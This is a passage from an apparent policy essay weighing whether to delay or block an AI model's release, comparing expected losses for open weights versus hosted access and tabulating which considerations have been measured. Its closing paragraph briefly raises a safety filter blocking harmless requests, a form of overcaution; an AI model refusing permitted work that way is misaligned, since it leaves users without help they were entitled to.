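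The strongest reason for precaution is that some releases are irreversible. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model gives attackers serious help, and a six-week delay costing $3 million would settle whether it does. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it might notice the attacks and shut the model down after $20 million of harm. The expected loss from releasing it now is $400,000, so the delay isn't worth its cost. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can stop the attacks, and the harm might reach $2 billion. The expected loss is then $40 million, so the delay is well worth its cost.

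Publishing the weights also rules out most milder measures, because an authority can't add a monitor to the copies or limit who uses them. A full block before release may therefore be necessary for open weights even when it would be excessive for the same model offered only through the company's website. Even then, the block could be temporary, with the developer offering the model through its website for several months and publishing the weights only if nothing serious turns up.

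A short delay is easier to defend than a long one because people can often catch up. A programmer who waits 18 days for a better model can still finish the program, though a patient who needed a diagnosis in June may not be helped by one in July. Blocking a release is also less suitable if a rival model already gives the same dangerous help. If the rival is merely likely to win customers, the block costs the developer more but is no less suitable.

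People argue about these considerations with great confidence, but have measured very little.

| Consideration | Which way it points | What anyone has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall published weights | Towards holding back | The fact isn't in doubt, but the $2 billion above is invented, and a real figure would be hard to estimate |
| People can make up for a short delay | Towards holding back, or at least against objecting | The length of the Fable 5 suspension, but not how much people caught up on |
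| Users lose benefits | Towards release | No figure in Anthropic's accounts; for ships, the days in port and typical charter rates |
| Other models give the same dangerous help | Towards release | Anthropic's tests of one finding on at least eight other models |
| Rivals win customers during a block | Towards release | No figure in Anthropic's accounts |

Anthropic could fill in some of the gaps from its own records by counting the sessions that broke off on 12 June, checking how many of those users finished the same work with Opus 4.8, and publishing how often the filter blocked harmless requests before and after the change. The next authority to consider a suspension could then compare it with at least one case where the effects on users had been measured.
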